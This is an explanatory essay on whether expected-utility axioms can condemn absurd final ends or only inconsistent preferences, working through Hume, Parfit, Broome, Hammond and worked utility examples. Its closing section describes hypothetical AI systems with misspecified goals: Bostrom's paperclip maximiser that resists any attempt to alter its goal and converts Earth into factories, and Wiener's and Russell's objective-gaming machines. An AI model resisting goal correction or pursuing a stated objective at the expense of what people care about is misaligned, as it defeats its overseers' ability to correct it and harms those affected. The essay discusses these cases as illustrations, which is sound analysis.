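# Can expected-utility theory detect insane values, or only inconsistent ones?

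## The question, and the terms it uses

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. A rational agent assigns a number to each possible outcome of an option, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest total. The theory's axioms are conditions on how an agent's preferences must fit together. Whether the theory also limits what an agent may prefer is less obvious. The usual test case comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he held that a man does not offend against reason if he prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Most people would call that man insane. The question is whether expected-utility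 theory gives a modern decision theorist any grounds for criticizing him.

Hume's claim follows from his view of what reason does, and he makes it without recommending the preference. He thinks reason finds out whether ideas agree with the things they represent, and a passion (his word for desires and emotions alike) doesn't represent anything. He writes that his anger no more refers to something beyond itself than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. A passion is therefore neither true nor false, and reason cannot contradict it. He allows that people can loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person acting on it chooses means that won't produce the end. Even then, he adds, the judgment is at fault, not the passion.

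People quote Hume's finger example more often than the two that follow it. In one, a man chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, so Hume's point is not about selfishness. In the other, a man prefers what he admits is his lesser good to his greater. Hume also has an explanation for the revulsion that the finger example produces. He thinks benevolence, love of life and kindness to children are passions too, but such calm ones that people mistake them for reason. On this account, the man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched lacks a feeling that the rest of us have, but he has made no error.

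### Outcomes, lotteries and numbers

Suppose Anna is going to a friend's birthday dinner and can take the bus or cycle. The bus is certain to get her there late and dry. The bicycle will get her there on time, but soaked if it rains. An *outcome* is a complete description of one way things may turn out, as far as the agent cares. Anna's three possible outcomes are on time and dry, late and dry, and on time and soaked. A *preference* ranks one thing above another, and Anna ranks the outcomes in that order. The bicycle gives her a *lottery*, which is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, the lottery is a 0.7 chance of arriving on time and dry and a 0.3 chance of arriving on time and soaked.

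A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected number (the sum of each number times its probability). The ends of the scale are arbitrary, so we can give the best outcome 10 and the worst 0. To find the number for the bus, we ask Anna what chance of rain would leave her indifferent between taking the bus and cycling. If she answers 40 per cent, the bus is worth the same as cycling at that chance, which is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. At a 30 per cent chance of rain, cycling is worth 7 and she cycles, while at 50 per cent it is worth 5 and she takes the bus. The 6 represents what she would choose, not how much she will enjoy the evening or whether the dinner is worth the trip.

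Anna wants the rain to hold off because she wants to arrive dry, and she wants to arrive because she wants her friend's company. If she wants that company for its own sake, it is a *final end*. In this report, "insane values" are final ends that nobody seems to have good reason to hold. The phrase does not refer to a clinical diagnosis.

These terms apply to Hume's man as easily as to Anna. He might assign a utility of 10 to a day on which nothing happens, 4 to the destruction of the world and 0 to a scratched finger. Suppose he can either press a button that destroys the world or leave it alone and face a 50 per cent chance of a scratch. Leaving it alone has an expected utility of 5, which is more than 4, so he doesn't press. If the chance of a scratch rises to 70 per cent, leaving the button alone is worth only 3, so he presses it, and his arithmetic is correct in both cases.

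### Three complaints

Someone who calls this man insane might mean that his preferences conflict. Suppose he also prefers a scratch to a headache, and a headache to the end of the world. Together with his preference for the end of the world over a scratch, these form a cycle, and no assignment of numbers can represent them. The decision theorist now has an objection, but it is to the three preferences taken together. He can meet it by dropping any one of them, including the sane preference for a headache over the end of the world. The *consistency check* detects this kind of conflict by testing whether an agent's preferences jointly satisfy the axioms.

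Or the complaint might be that he is wrong about the facts. Perhaps he thinks that a scratch will start an infection that torments everyone alive for centuries. In Hume's own example, a man wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and stops wanting it when he learns that it isn't. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, distinguishes what a person has reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for him to do, which depends on his beliefs. If a man falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he only thinks he has a reason to jump.

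It also matters how someone came by the false belief. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, give two versions of Bernard Williams's old example of someone who believes that a glass of petrol is gin and tonic. In one, a barman hands over the glass in response to an order, and the petrol looks and smells like gin. In the other, it smells like petrol and is sitting in a mechanic's garage. Both drinkers have the same false belief, but only the one in the garage is unreasonable. Both pass the consistency check, because an expected-utility calculation takes an agent's probabilities as given, however he arrived at them.

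Most people would object that the end Hume's man pursues is not worth having, and this objection applies even when he has all the facts right and his preferences are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a purer example, a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war. He knows that pressing a certain button will do it, and he intends to press it. His attitudes are completely coherent. He ought to press the button if reasons come from desires, but presumably not if they come from what is of independent value.

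Parfit, who defends a value-based theory, thinks this is the deepest disagreement between the two kinds of theory. He thinks that the most important practical reasons are reasons for having desires, and that desire-based theories can neither allow for these reasons nor explain them. He grants that desire-based theories are more widely accepted and that social scientists often define rationality in their terms.

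The *reflective-equilibrium check* is a better candidate for dealing with bad ends. A person adjusts particular judgements, general principles and background beliefs to fit one another until none needs revision, and sees which values survive. The check's main purpose here is to subject ends themselves to criticism, which the consistency check does not attempt. It may also catch factual errors, since the person revises background beliefs too.

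### One kind of rationality or two

In their 2023 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip call a person *structurally rational* when her attitudes cohere with one another, and *substantively rational* when she responds properly to her reasons. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse race may have coherent attitudes, but he is substantively irrational because he has strong reasons not to make the bet.

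A charge of structural irrationality is usually about a combination of attitudes, and an observer can make it without judging any of them individually. In one of the entry's examples, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should give up, but agree that he can't keep both. They don't need to know anything about his situation and can largely ignore what the beliefs are about. The same is true of someone who finds a circle in a set of preferences, and Worsnip, in *Immorality and Irrationality*, accordingly lists transitive (non-circular) preferences among the structural requirements.

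Stephen Darwall had already treated maximising expected utility as a requirement of coherence in 1983, for a reason that bears directly on insane values. Suppose Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, yet she does not intend to use one. Something is wrong with Jo. But if the explanation is that she has a strong reason to use a cleaver, then anybody can create reasons for murder by adopting murderous ends. Darwall's answer is that Jo violates a requirement of coherence, and that this implies nothing about what she has reason to do. Likewise, the fact that 4 is more than 3 shows that pressing the button fits the man's other preferences, but it does not give him a reason to press it.

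Fogal and Worsnip defend the view that these are two distinct kinds of rationality by counting mistakes. Suppose Tom believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly and, having tried several times, that he himself can't. He makes one mistake in believing he is Superman against his evidence, and another in holding three beliefs that are inconsistent. The second can't be a further failure to follow his evidence, because his evidence supports his belief that he can't fly. His brother Tim differs only in believing that he *can* fly. Tim follows his evidence less well than Tom but is more consistent, which is hard to express with a single notion of rationality. The distinction also applies to ends. Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, which gives her no great pleasure and serves no other purpose, but she can't be bothered to keep track of the number. Keeping track would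 make her coherent, but she would still have little reason to count the grass.

The distinction also blocks an argument that Philippa Foot made in 1972. She wrote that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be defeating his own purposes, so he need not be irrational, and Foot concluded that morality does not necessarily give everyone reasons to act. Worsnip replies that this argument uses "irrational" in two senses. The villain may well be coherent, but Foot's conclusion requires that he is not ignoring any reasons, and coherence doesn't establish that. It is easy to make the same mistake about Hume's man and conclude that, because his preferences satisfy the axioms, nothing is wrong with what he wants.

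Not everyone accepts that there are two kinds of rationality. John Broome uses "rational" only for coherence. He argues that whether a person is rational depends only on her mind, while her reasons can change without any change in her mind. Suppose Lois is about to eat fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is not irrational if she does. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that it only requires people to respond to reasons their evidence makes available. Since Broome agrees that people have reasons and ought to act on them, some of this dispute may be about how to use the word "rational".

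Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord instead explain coherence in terms of reasons. Kiesewetter counts attitudes as incoherent when at least one of them is guaranteed to lack the support of reasons, whatever the situation. This works well for contradictory beliefs, since no body of evidence sufficiently supports both, but less well where reasons leave a choice open. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe someone whose reasons permit a trip to the supermarket without requiring it. He intends to go, believes that he must get on his bike to do so, and does not intend to get on his bike. Each attitude is permissible on its own, but the combination is not. Kiesewetter answers that people who keep intentions they won't carry out are liable to waste resources, so they do have a reason not to keep them. Tastes look harder to deal with. Reasons seem to permit liking vanilla better than chocolate, chocolate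 better than lemon, and lemon better than vanilla when each pair is considered separately, yet decision theorists object to the circle.

Ralph Wedgwood holds that the two standards are the same, because a person's evidence is part of her mind and responding to it is a kind of coherence. Fogal and Worsnip think this uses "coherence" too broadly, because someone who honestly overestimates how well her evidence supports a home win has made a mistake, but her attitudes do not conflict.

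For Hume's man, these positions differ mostly in what they call the fault. Broome can say that the man ought not to press the button without calling him irrational, while Fogal and Worsnip can call him substantively irrational. On all of these views, a bad end does not by itself violate the axioms.

### Hume and the Humeans

Philosophers who think that reason cannot criticise an individual preference are usually called Humeans. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) sorts them into two camps. An extreme Humean holds only that no preference can be irrational. A *moderate Humean* adds that some sets of preferences are irrational, even though no preference in the set is irrational alone. Broome doubts that the moderate position is stable because, as Mamou summarises his argument, even the ban on circular preferences rules out nothing without some further limit on preferences.

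Hume was not a moderate Humean. Robert Nozick presented consistency conditions on preferences as a small step *beyond* Hume, and the economist Robert Sugden has argued that Hume's own theory of choice is a different one. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, goes further and doubts that Hume had a theory of practical rationality at all, though he counts the modern theories as descendants in spirit. The *Treatise* supports these readings. Hume explicitly says there that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's lesser good. And if a passion represents nothing, two passions cannot contradict each other. Moderate Humeans therefore need another basis for their ban on conflicting preferences, and they usually look to the axioms of expected-utility theory.

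## How the axioms test a set of preferences

The four standard axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who asked in the 1940s which preferences over lotteries a utility function can represent.

In the axioms, L, M and N stand for any lotteries, and pL + (1 − p)N is a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. L ≿ M means that the agent finds L at least as good as M. If L ≿ M but not M ≿ L, the agent strictly prefers L, written L ≻ M. If L ≿ M and M ≿ L, the agent is indifferent, written L ~ M. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. A lottery whose prizes are lotteries counts as the simple lottery with the same overall probability of each final prize, so a 1/2 chance of a lottery that gives a prize with probability 1/2 counts as a 1/4 chance of that prize.

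### The four axioms

- *Completeness*: for any L and M, either L ≿ M or M ≿ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N. This rules out circles.
- *Continuity*: if L ≿ M ≿ N, then for some probability p, pL + (1 − p)N ~ M. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between, so no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble that might lead to it.
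- *Independence*: for any N and any p above 0, L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing the same thing into two lotteries, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

Suppose Anna prefers a free train ticket to a free bus ticket. Independence then requires her to prefer a coin toss that gives her the train ticket on heads and an umbrella on tails to one that gives her the bus ticket on heads and the same umbrella on tails. Most rival theories weaken or drop this axiom, partly because of some choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Peter Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, explains why p has to be above 0. At p = 0 both mixtures are N, which is as good as itself, so the axiom would make the agent indifferent between all options.

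Completeness is also disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers don't think rationality requires a person to have a view about every pair of options. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey and require only that she be able to fill in the gaps without breaking the other requirements.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that

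L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L) is the expected utility of L. This is a representation theorem, and it makes the consistency check possible. Nobody has to look inside the agent's head for a utility function. It is enough to compare his preferences with the axioms.

### Where the numbers come from

The proof constructs u the same way we found a number for Anna's bus. If there are finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity let us rank them from worst to best. We assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, unless the agent is indifferent between all of them, in which case they all get the same number. For any outcome x in between, continuity guarantees that there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a lottery with chance p of the best outcome and chance 1 − p of the worst, and we set u(x) equal to this p.

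In any lottery, Independence allows us to replace each prize with the mixture of the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds equally good. The lottery then offers only the best and worst outcomes, and its chance of the best outcome is the sum of each original prize's probability times its u, which is the expected utility. Independence also implies that the agent prefers whichever of two such lotteries has the greater chance of the best outcome. He therefore ranks lotteries by expected utility, even if he never calculates it.

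Because the ends of the scale are arbitrary, decision theorists call u *unique up to positive affine transformation*. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does every function a × u + b where a is positive, and no other function does. Temperature scales work the same way. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers but not which day was hotter, or whether the rise from Monday to Tuesday was twice the rise from Tuesday to Wednesday.

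Changing the utilities can change which option a person should choose, even if the order of the outcomes stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. She most prefers being dry with her hands free, then being dry but carrying the umbrella, then being wet. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so she should take it. If they are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The two sets of utilities rank the outcomes identically but represent different preferences about risk.

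A utility of 0 does not mean that an outcome is worthless, and 10 does not mean twice as good as 5. We also can't compare utilities across people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who rank three holidays the same way and accept the same gambles between them, although the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true for one person and only from bad to quite bad for the other. The same utility function represents both people. So if Hume's man puts the destruction of the world at the top of his scale, we can't tell from the scale whether he longs for it or finds it very slightly less annoying than the alternatives.

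### A man who passes, then fails

His utilities for a quiet day, the destruction of the world and a scratched finger were 10, 4 and 0. Dividing by four gives 2.5, 1 and 0, which is an allowable transformation and changes none of his choices. Now leave out the quiet day and add a headache, which he places between the other two:

u(world destroyed) = 1, u(headache) = 0.4, u(finger scratched) = 0.

The 0.4 means that he is indifferent between a headache for sure and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance that the world ends and a 60 per cent chance of a scratch, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. If he ranks all other lotteries over these outcomes by expected utility, using the same numbers, his preferences satisfy every axiom and pass the consistency check.

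Suppose he also says he would rather have the headache than a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of destruction and a 50 per cent chance of a scratch. By his own numbers, the gamble is worth 0.5, which is more than the headache.

Choosing different numbers won't help him, as long as he keeps his other two preferences. Each lottery can be run by drawing one of ten numbered tickets. In the lottery that he finds exactly as good as a headache, tickets 1 to 4 end the world and tickets 5 to 10 scratch his finger. The even-chance lottery differs only in that ticket 5 also ends the world. He prefers the end of the world to a scratch, so by independence he must prefer the even-chance lottery to the first one. By transitivity he must then prefer it to the headache. But he prefers the headache to the even-chance lottery, so his preferences fail the test.

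He prefers destruction to a scratch, is indifferent between a headache and a 40 per cent chance of destruction, and prefers the headache to a 50 per cent chance of destruction. These three preferences conflict, and he can restore consistency by giving up any one of them.

| What he gives up | u(world destroyed) | u(headache) | u(finger scratched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring the headache to the even chance | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
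| Being indifferent at 40 per cent | 1 | 0.6, for example | 0 |
| Preferring destruction to a scratch | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

All three repaired versions of him satisfy the axioms. After the first repair, he wants destruction more steadily than before and takes the even chance whenever someone offers it. After the second, he is slightly less keen on destruction but still prefers it to a headache. After the third, he prefers the headache to destruction, but he still considers a certain headache as bad as a 40 per cent chance that everyone dies.

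The axioms don't determine which of his conflicting preferences he should change. Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes two instructions that "maximise expected utility" can mean. The first is to maximise the expectation of the utility function you already have. The second is to have preferences that maximise the expectation of some utility function. Obeying the axioms is equivalent only to the second, and a person can do that by changing any of the preferences that conflict.

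The first instruction might single out one repair, but only if the man has a utility function while his preferences conflict. Many decision theorists deny that he does. Johanna Thoma explains in *Decision Theory* that they treat utility as a convenient way to represent preferences that satisfy the axioms, so someone who breaks the axioms has no utility function to go back to. Others think utility measures something psychological, such as strength of desire. On their view, there may be a fact about how strongly he desires the end of the world even while his preferences conflict. But if the headache really does stand at 0.4 on that scale, the repair is for him to stop preferring it to the even chance, which would make him pursue the end of the world more reliably.

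### Any utility function will do

The man can become a consistent destroyer because the axioms don't restrict which numbers go with which outcomes. Suppose we assign real numbers to any list of outcomes, even at random. An agent who ranks lotteries by the expected value of those numbers satisfies the axioms.

Of any two expected values, one is at least as great as the other, so his preferences are complete. "At least as great as" is transitive, and so are they. For continuity, suppose that EU(L) ≥ EU(M) ≥ EU(N). If all three are equal, any p will do. Otherwise let

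p = (EU(M) − EU(N)) / (EU(L) − EU(N)),

and the mixture pL + (1 − p)N is worth exactly as much as M. For independence, note that the mixture pL + (1 − p)N has an expected utility of p × EU(L) + (1 − p) × EU(N). If we put M in place of L, only the first term changes. Since p is above 0, the mixture containing L is at least as good as the mixture containing M exactly when L is at least as good as M. The agent satisfies all four axioms, whatever numbers came out of the hat.

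The axioms allow an agent to have the utility function −u, where u is a sensible person's utility function. Such an agent reverses every one of the sensible person's preferences, and does so with perfect consistency. Hammond complains about this kind of permissiveness when he writes that "one should not minimize what it is rational to maximize!"

We can reach the same conclusion without mentioning utility. Each axiom applies to *any* lotteries L, M and N, and none of them names an outcome. This is especially plain in *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which states the axioms in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Its preferences are over lotteries on a set called X, and the axioms don't specify what X contains. So if we swap two outcomes throughout a set of preferences, writing "scratch" wherever it had "destruction" and the reverse, every case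 in which the old preferences satisfied an axiom becomes a case in which the new ones satisfy it. The new set therefore passes if the old one did.

An ordinary woman might assign a utility of 1 to a scratch, 0.999999 to a headache and 0 to the destruction of the world. She prefers a scratch to a headache, but she will accept the headache if the alternative is a scratch with more than a one-in-a-million risk that the world ends instead. If we swap the utilities of the scratch and the destruction of the world, we get a man who would rather see the world end than have a headache. He will accept the headache only if the alternative is the end of the world with more than a one-in-a-million risk of a scratch instead. A test that uses only the axioms can't reject his preferences without also rejecting hers.

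The axioms do exclude some patterns of valuing. Continuity, for instance, excludes anyone who would refuse even a tiny chance of some outcome in exchange for an improvement elsewhere, whether that outcome is nuclear war or a scratched finger. The argument also takes the list of outcomes as fixed, and people can disagree about what belongs on it.

### Cycles and the money pump

David Wallace's *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* (2002) uses an example to distinguish strange preferences from inconsistent ones. A decision theorist would consider someone who chooses to jump into an alligator pit merely unusual, though most of us would call him irrational. The decision theorist would also call him irrational if he preferred alligator pits to snake pits and snake pits to scorpion pits, but chose a scorpion pit over an alligator pit.

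The *money pump* is the traditional explanation of what is wrong with the circle. Suppose the man holds a ticket for the scorpion pit. A dealer offers to exchange it for a ticket to the snake pit for a penny. He prefers snakes to scorpions, so he pays. He pays a second penny to exchange snakes for alligators, and a third to exchange alligators for scorpions. He liked each trade when he made it, but he now has the ticket he started with and is three pence poorer, and the dealer can begin again.

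Hammond states what the argument assumes. Let (a, m) be the combination of option a and an amount of money m. There must be some small sum ε such that, however much money the man has left,

(a, m − ε) ≻ (b, m), (b, m − ε) ≻ (c, m) and (c, m − ε) ≻ (a, m).

If he pays ε for each trade, he has lost 3nε after n times round the circle. But a man with circular preferences might not keep paying the same amount. He might pay a penny for the first trade, half a penny for the second, a quarter for the third and so on, so the dealer never gets more than two pence. He might also care less about which pit he gets as he becomes poorer. And since the pump involves only choices between pairs, it doesn't show how he ought to choose from all three pits at once. Hammond concludes that the argument does not establish that a consumer should remove every intransitivity from his preferences.

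The pump may reveal a defect even if nobody operates it. Buchak reports that its defenders don't regard the loss of money as the main problem. The man accepts the three trades one by one but would reject them as a package, because together they amount to giving away three pence for nothing. He therefore values the same thing differently depending on its description. This criticism depends on his own preferences, including his preference for more money over less, and it provides no grounds for telling him to avoid the pits. If he drops his preference for scorpions over alligators, and ranks alligators first, then snakes, then scorpions, then staying at home, the dealer can't exploit him.

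Hammond prefers an argument from decision trees, which are diagrams of choices that an agent makes in sequence. For example, Ulysses would most like to hear the Sirens and sail on, would settle for staying out of earshot, and least wants to end up on the rocks. He also knows that once he hears the singing he will want to steer towards it. If he could make a single binding choice in advance, he would hear the Sirens and escape. If he has to choose in two stages, he either goes near and is wrecked or stays away. Hammond's central requirement is that the number of stages should not affect where an agent ends up when the same outcomes are available. With some supporting conditions, he derives completeness, transitivity and independence from this requirement, and adds continuity separately.

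This gives the axioms a better foundation but adds no restriction on ends. Hammond also shows the converse, that for any preference ordering over outcomes, however unreasonable, some way of behaving in decision trees follows the ordering and meets his requirements. A man who most wanted to be wrecked on the rocks, and kept wanting it at every stage, would meet them more easily than Ulysses does.

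### Coherent but absurd beliefs

So far the probabilities have been given in advance, as they are in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives both an agent's probabilities and utilities from his preferences between acts. The idea is that preferences between bets reveal beliefs. If you would rather win a prize when a coin lands heads than when it lands tails, you must think heads more likely. If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a single set of probabilities, which obey the laws of probability but need not be sensible.

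Someone who is 99.9 per cent confident that the Earth is flat and 0.1 per cent confident that it isn't has probabilities that add up to 1, and he can bet in accordance with them. Hammond's version of the theory is stricter than Savage's because it requires an agent to give every possibility a probability above zero and to revise his probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for taking account of new evidence. The flat-earther can meet both requirements. If he sees a photograph of a round Earth but thinks such a photograph is as likely on a flat Earth as on a round one, because the space agencies would have faked it, Bayes's rule leaves him 99.9 per cent confident.

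Hammond says his version seems to offer only one piece of advice about beliefs, which is to be broad-minded, and he thinks too much broad-mindedness is itself irrational. People should not believe that the Earth is flat, and they should expect the sun to rise tomorrow. Explaining what justifies such expectations is the problem of induction, which he doesn't think anyone has resolved very well.

Buchak compares the axioms with logic, which we can use to test whether a person's beliefs are consistent without knowing whether any of them is reasonable. In the same way, we can tell whether preferences satisfy the axioms "without regard to the content" of those preferences.

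The probability axioms also have no rule about content, which is a problem for anyone who infers from the theorem that no end is irrational. Nobody concludes that flat-earthers are reasonable because their probabilities add up to 1. If the lack of such a rule doesn't excuse an absurd belief, it doesn't excuse an absurd desire either. A Humean can fairly answer that beliefs are answerable to evidence, while it is disputed whether desires are answerable to anything. For those who think of utility as strength of desire, Buchak suggests two standards that might apply: whether a person's desires track what would satisfy her, and whether they track what is good. Hume would reject the second because of his view of the passions, which the axioms neither support nor contradict.

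### Is the theory better for not judging ends?

Expected-value theory originally gave everyone the same end, money. Buchak traces the first version to Blaise Pascal, who in the seventeenth century valued a gamble by the average amount of money it would bring. This rule implies that someone with one dollar left should be indifferent between keeping it and staking it on an even chance of two dollars, even if losing means not eating.

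In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with its utility, which he took to grow with the logarithm of a person's wealth. He thought it made sense for a rich man, but not for a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for a 50 per cent chance of 20,000. This improved on Pascal, but Bernoulli still assumed that the same formula suited everyone. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill later identified utility with pleasure and the absence of pain. Thoma points out that if rationality required people to maximise their own expected pleasure, true altruism could never be rational.

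Each of these proposals implies that some sensible people are irrational. The modern theory avoids this by letting agents have their own ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of someone who would rather give to charity than spend the money on lavish dinners, and a father who would rather die than let his child die. Both can maximise expected utility. There may be no single good that rationality requires everyone to pursue, and no correct answer to whether an ascetic monk has a better life than a happy libertine. An adviser who knows the odds can help both the monk and the libertine without persuading either to live differently. She can also use the theory to predict what a dangerous man will do, which she couldn't if it only represented people with decent ends.

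Any list of approved ends would be controversial, and the people who drew it up would probably leave out something that others reasonably care about. That is a good reason to keep ends out of the axioms, but there may still be something wrong with wanting the world to end. A theory can be incomplete because it leaves a question open, even if it is right to leave it open.

Thoma writes that if some ends are irrational in themselves, expected-utility theory is "at best" an incomplete theory of practical rationality. A moderate Humean can accept this conditional because he denies that any ends are irrational in themselves. Parfit can accept it too, and would add that the part the theory leaves out is the more important one.

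Even when a person's ends aren't bad, the axioms may miss a fault in his preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that there are many ways to have consistent preferences, and that surely not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's own true ends. Suppose a man's deepest desire is for the world to continue, but through some confusion he consistently prefers, in every lottery, that it end. If desires are more than preferences, he is failing by his own standards, yet he still satisfies the axioms. Buchak makes the same point more technically, noting that a person who satisfies the axioms maximises the expectation of *some* utility function, but that it takes a further principle to guarantee that the function is his own.

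Hammond states outright that full rationality is "much more than mere structural consistency", and he thinks that people often need guidance about what to prefer. For example, he says that people with savings should use them to pay off expensive credit-card debt, and that many people should buy fewer lottery tickets. Expected-utility theory can already help with the debt, because someone who wants to be richer but leaves the debt unpaid is choosing a bad means to his own end. Hammond also says that people should avoid excessive risks of death or mutilation, and that full rationality may require respect for other people and for animals. The theory can't help here, because someone who cares about none of these things need not violate any axiom. Hammond says that economists know little about which preferences are rational, and he leaves the question to philosophers.

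## Strange objectives that pass the test

The best-known agents with absurd goals but consistent preferences come from writing about artificial intelligence. Writers in that field have a practical reason to invent them, because a programmer might mistakenly give a machine a goal that would be hard to find in a person, such as making paperclips and nothing else.

In some cases, the agent itself has a bizarre final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He imagines others that calculate the decimal places of pi forever or make as many paperclips as they can. In the other cases, someone with ordinary goals states an objective that omits most of what he cares about, and gets what he asked for. King Midas, for example, wishes that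 everything he touches would turn to gold, and then cannot eat because his food turns to gold.

The sand-counter wants a count and gets one, so it has no reason to complain. Anyone who criticises it has to argue that counting sand is not worth doing. Midas, by contrast, can object to the result himself, because his wish left out something he wanted all along, which was to be able to eat.

### The paperclip machine

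In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argues that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, he writes, and it would resist any attempt to alter this goal. He suggests that well-meaning programmers might create such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goals, and that it could turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

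Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden in the summer of 2003. That March, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, had sent a message to the Extropians mailing list that mentioned in passing hostile AIs that would devote their intelligence to making an infinite number of paperclips. Nobody has confirmed an earlier public mention. Since Bostrom probably wrote his paper some months before the conference, we can't tell from the dates who thought of the example first.

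The two men also used the paperclip maximizer to make different points. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on a forum where people discuss AI risk, notes that many readers imagine a machine that somebody told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a different failure, in which the designers give the machine some other goal and its internal processes converge on one that looks completely arbitrary to us.

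In Bostrom's version, the programmers are like Midas and the machine is like the sand-counter. In Yudkowsky's version, nobody asked for anything like paperclips. The difference matters a great deal to an engineer trying to prevent the accident, but it doesn't affect the consistency check, which applies to the preferences the machine ends up with. A machine that maximises the expected number of paperclips passes the check, like any other expected-utility maximiser, even if it demolishes a town to make room for a factory.

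The LessWrong entry concedes that this may look more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence. It would be stupid in a human, because humans want life, love and variety, and someone who gave them all up for paperclips would be failing to get what he wants. The machine never wanted those things, so it doesn't fail in this way when it gives them up.

### Asking for the wrong thing

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about badly stated objectives in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He considers a machine that learns when to push the button in a nuclear war. Enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity, so it has to practise on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what we want for our country, he writes, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything we care about,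 including national survival.

Wiener compares this with stories in which magic carries out requests literally. The sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water for him, and it nearly drowns him before his master returns. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation.

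In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) describes mathematically what these stories have in common. If a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If we care about one of those other variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

For example, suppose a factory owner has 100 units of labour and materials. She can put c of them into paperclips and the remaining e = 100 − c into everything else she cares about, such as food and medicine. She values both, but the more she has of either, the less another unit adds. The real value of a division to her is

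V = √c + √e.

She tells a machine to maximise c. It starts with 20 units in paperclips and moves the rest across one at a time.

| Paperclips, c (the stated objective) | Everything else, e | Real value, V |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Up to c = 50, each unit adds more to √c than it takes away from √e, so the machine does what she wants as well as what she asked for. If she inspects its work at c = 40, both its objective and √c + √e have risen, and she may well conclude that she chose a good objective. After 50, each unit lowers that sum by more than the one before. The thirty units from 50 to 80 lower it by 0.7, while the final unit lowers it by almost 1. The machine has no reason to stop, because each unit still raises its objective by one.

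Mentioning the other goods wouldn't necessarily help her. If she tells the machine to maximise c + e/10, it still gains 0.9 for every unit it moves into paperclips, so it still ends at c = 100. She would have to get the trade-off roughly right as well.

The consistency check gives the owner no warning, because the machine's preferences pass it as easily as her own. Suppose each of them can choose between an even split of the 100 units for certain and a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of putting everything into paperclips and a 49 per cent chance of putting nothing into them. The machine takes the gamble, because it puts an average of 51 units into paperclips and the split puts in 50. The owner values either outcome of the gamble at 10 and the even split at 14.1, so she takes the split. We can't tell from the axioms which ranking is hers.

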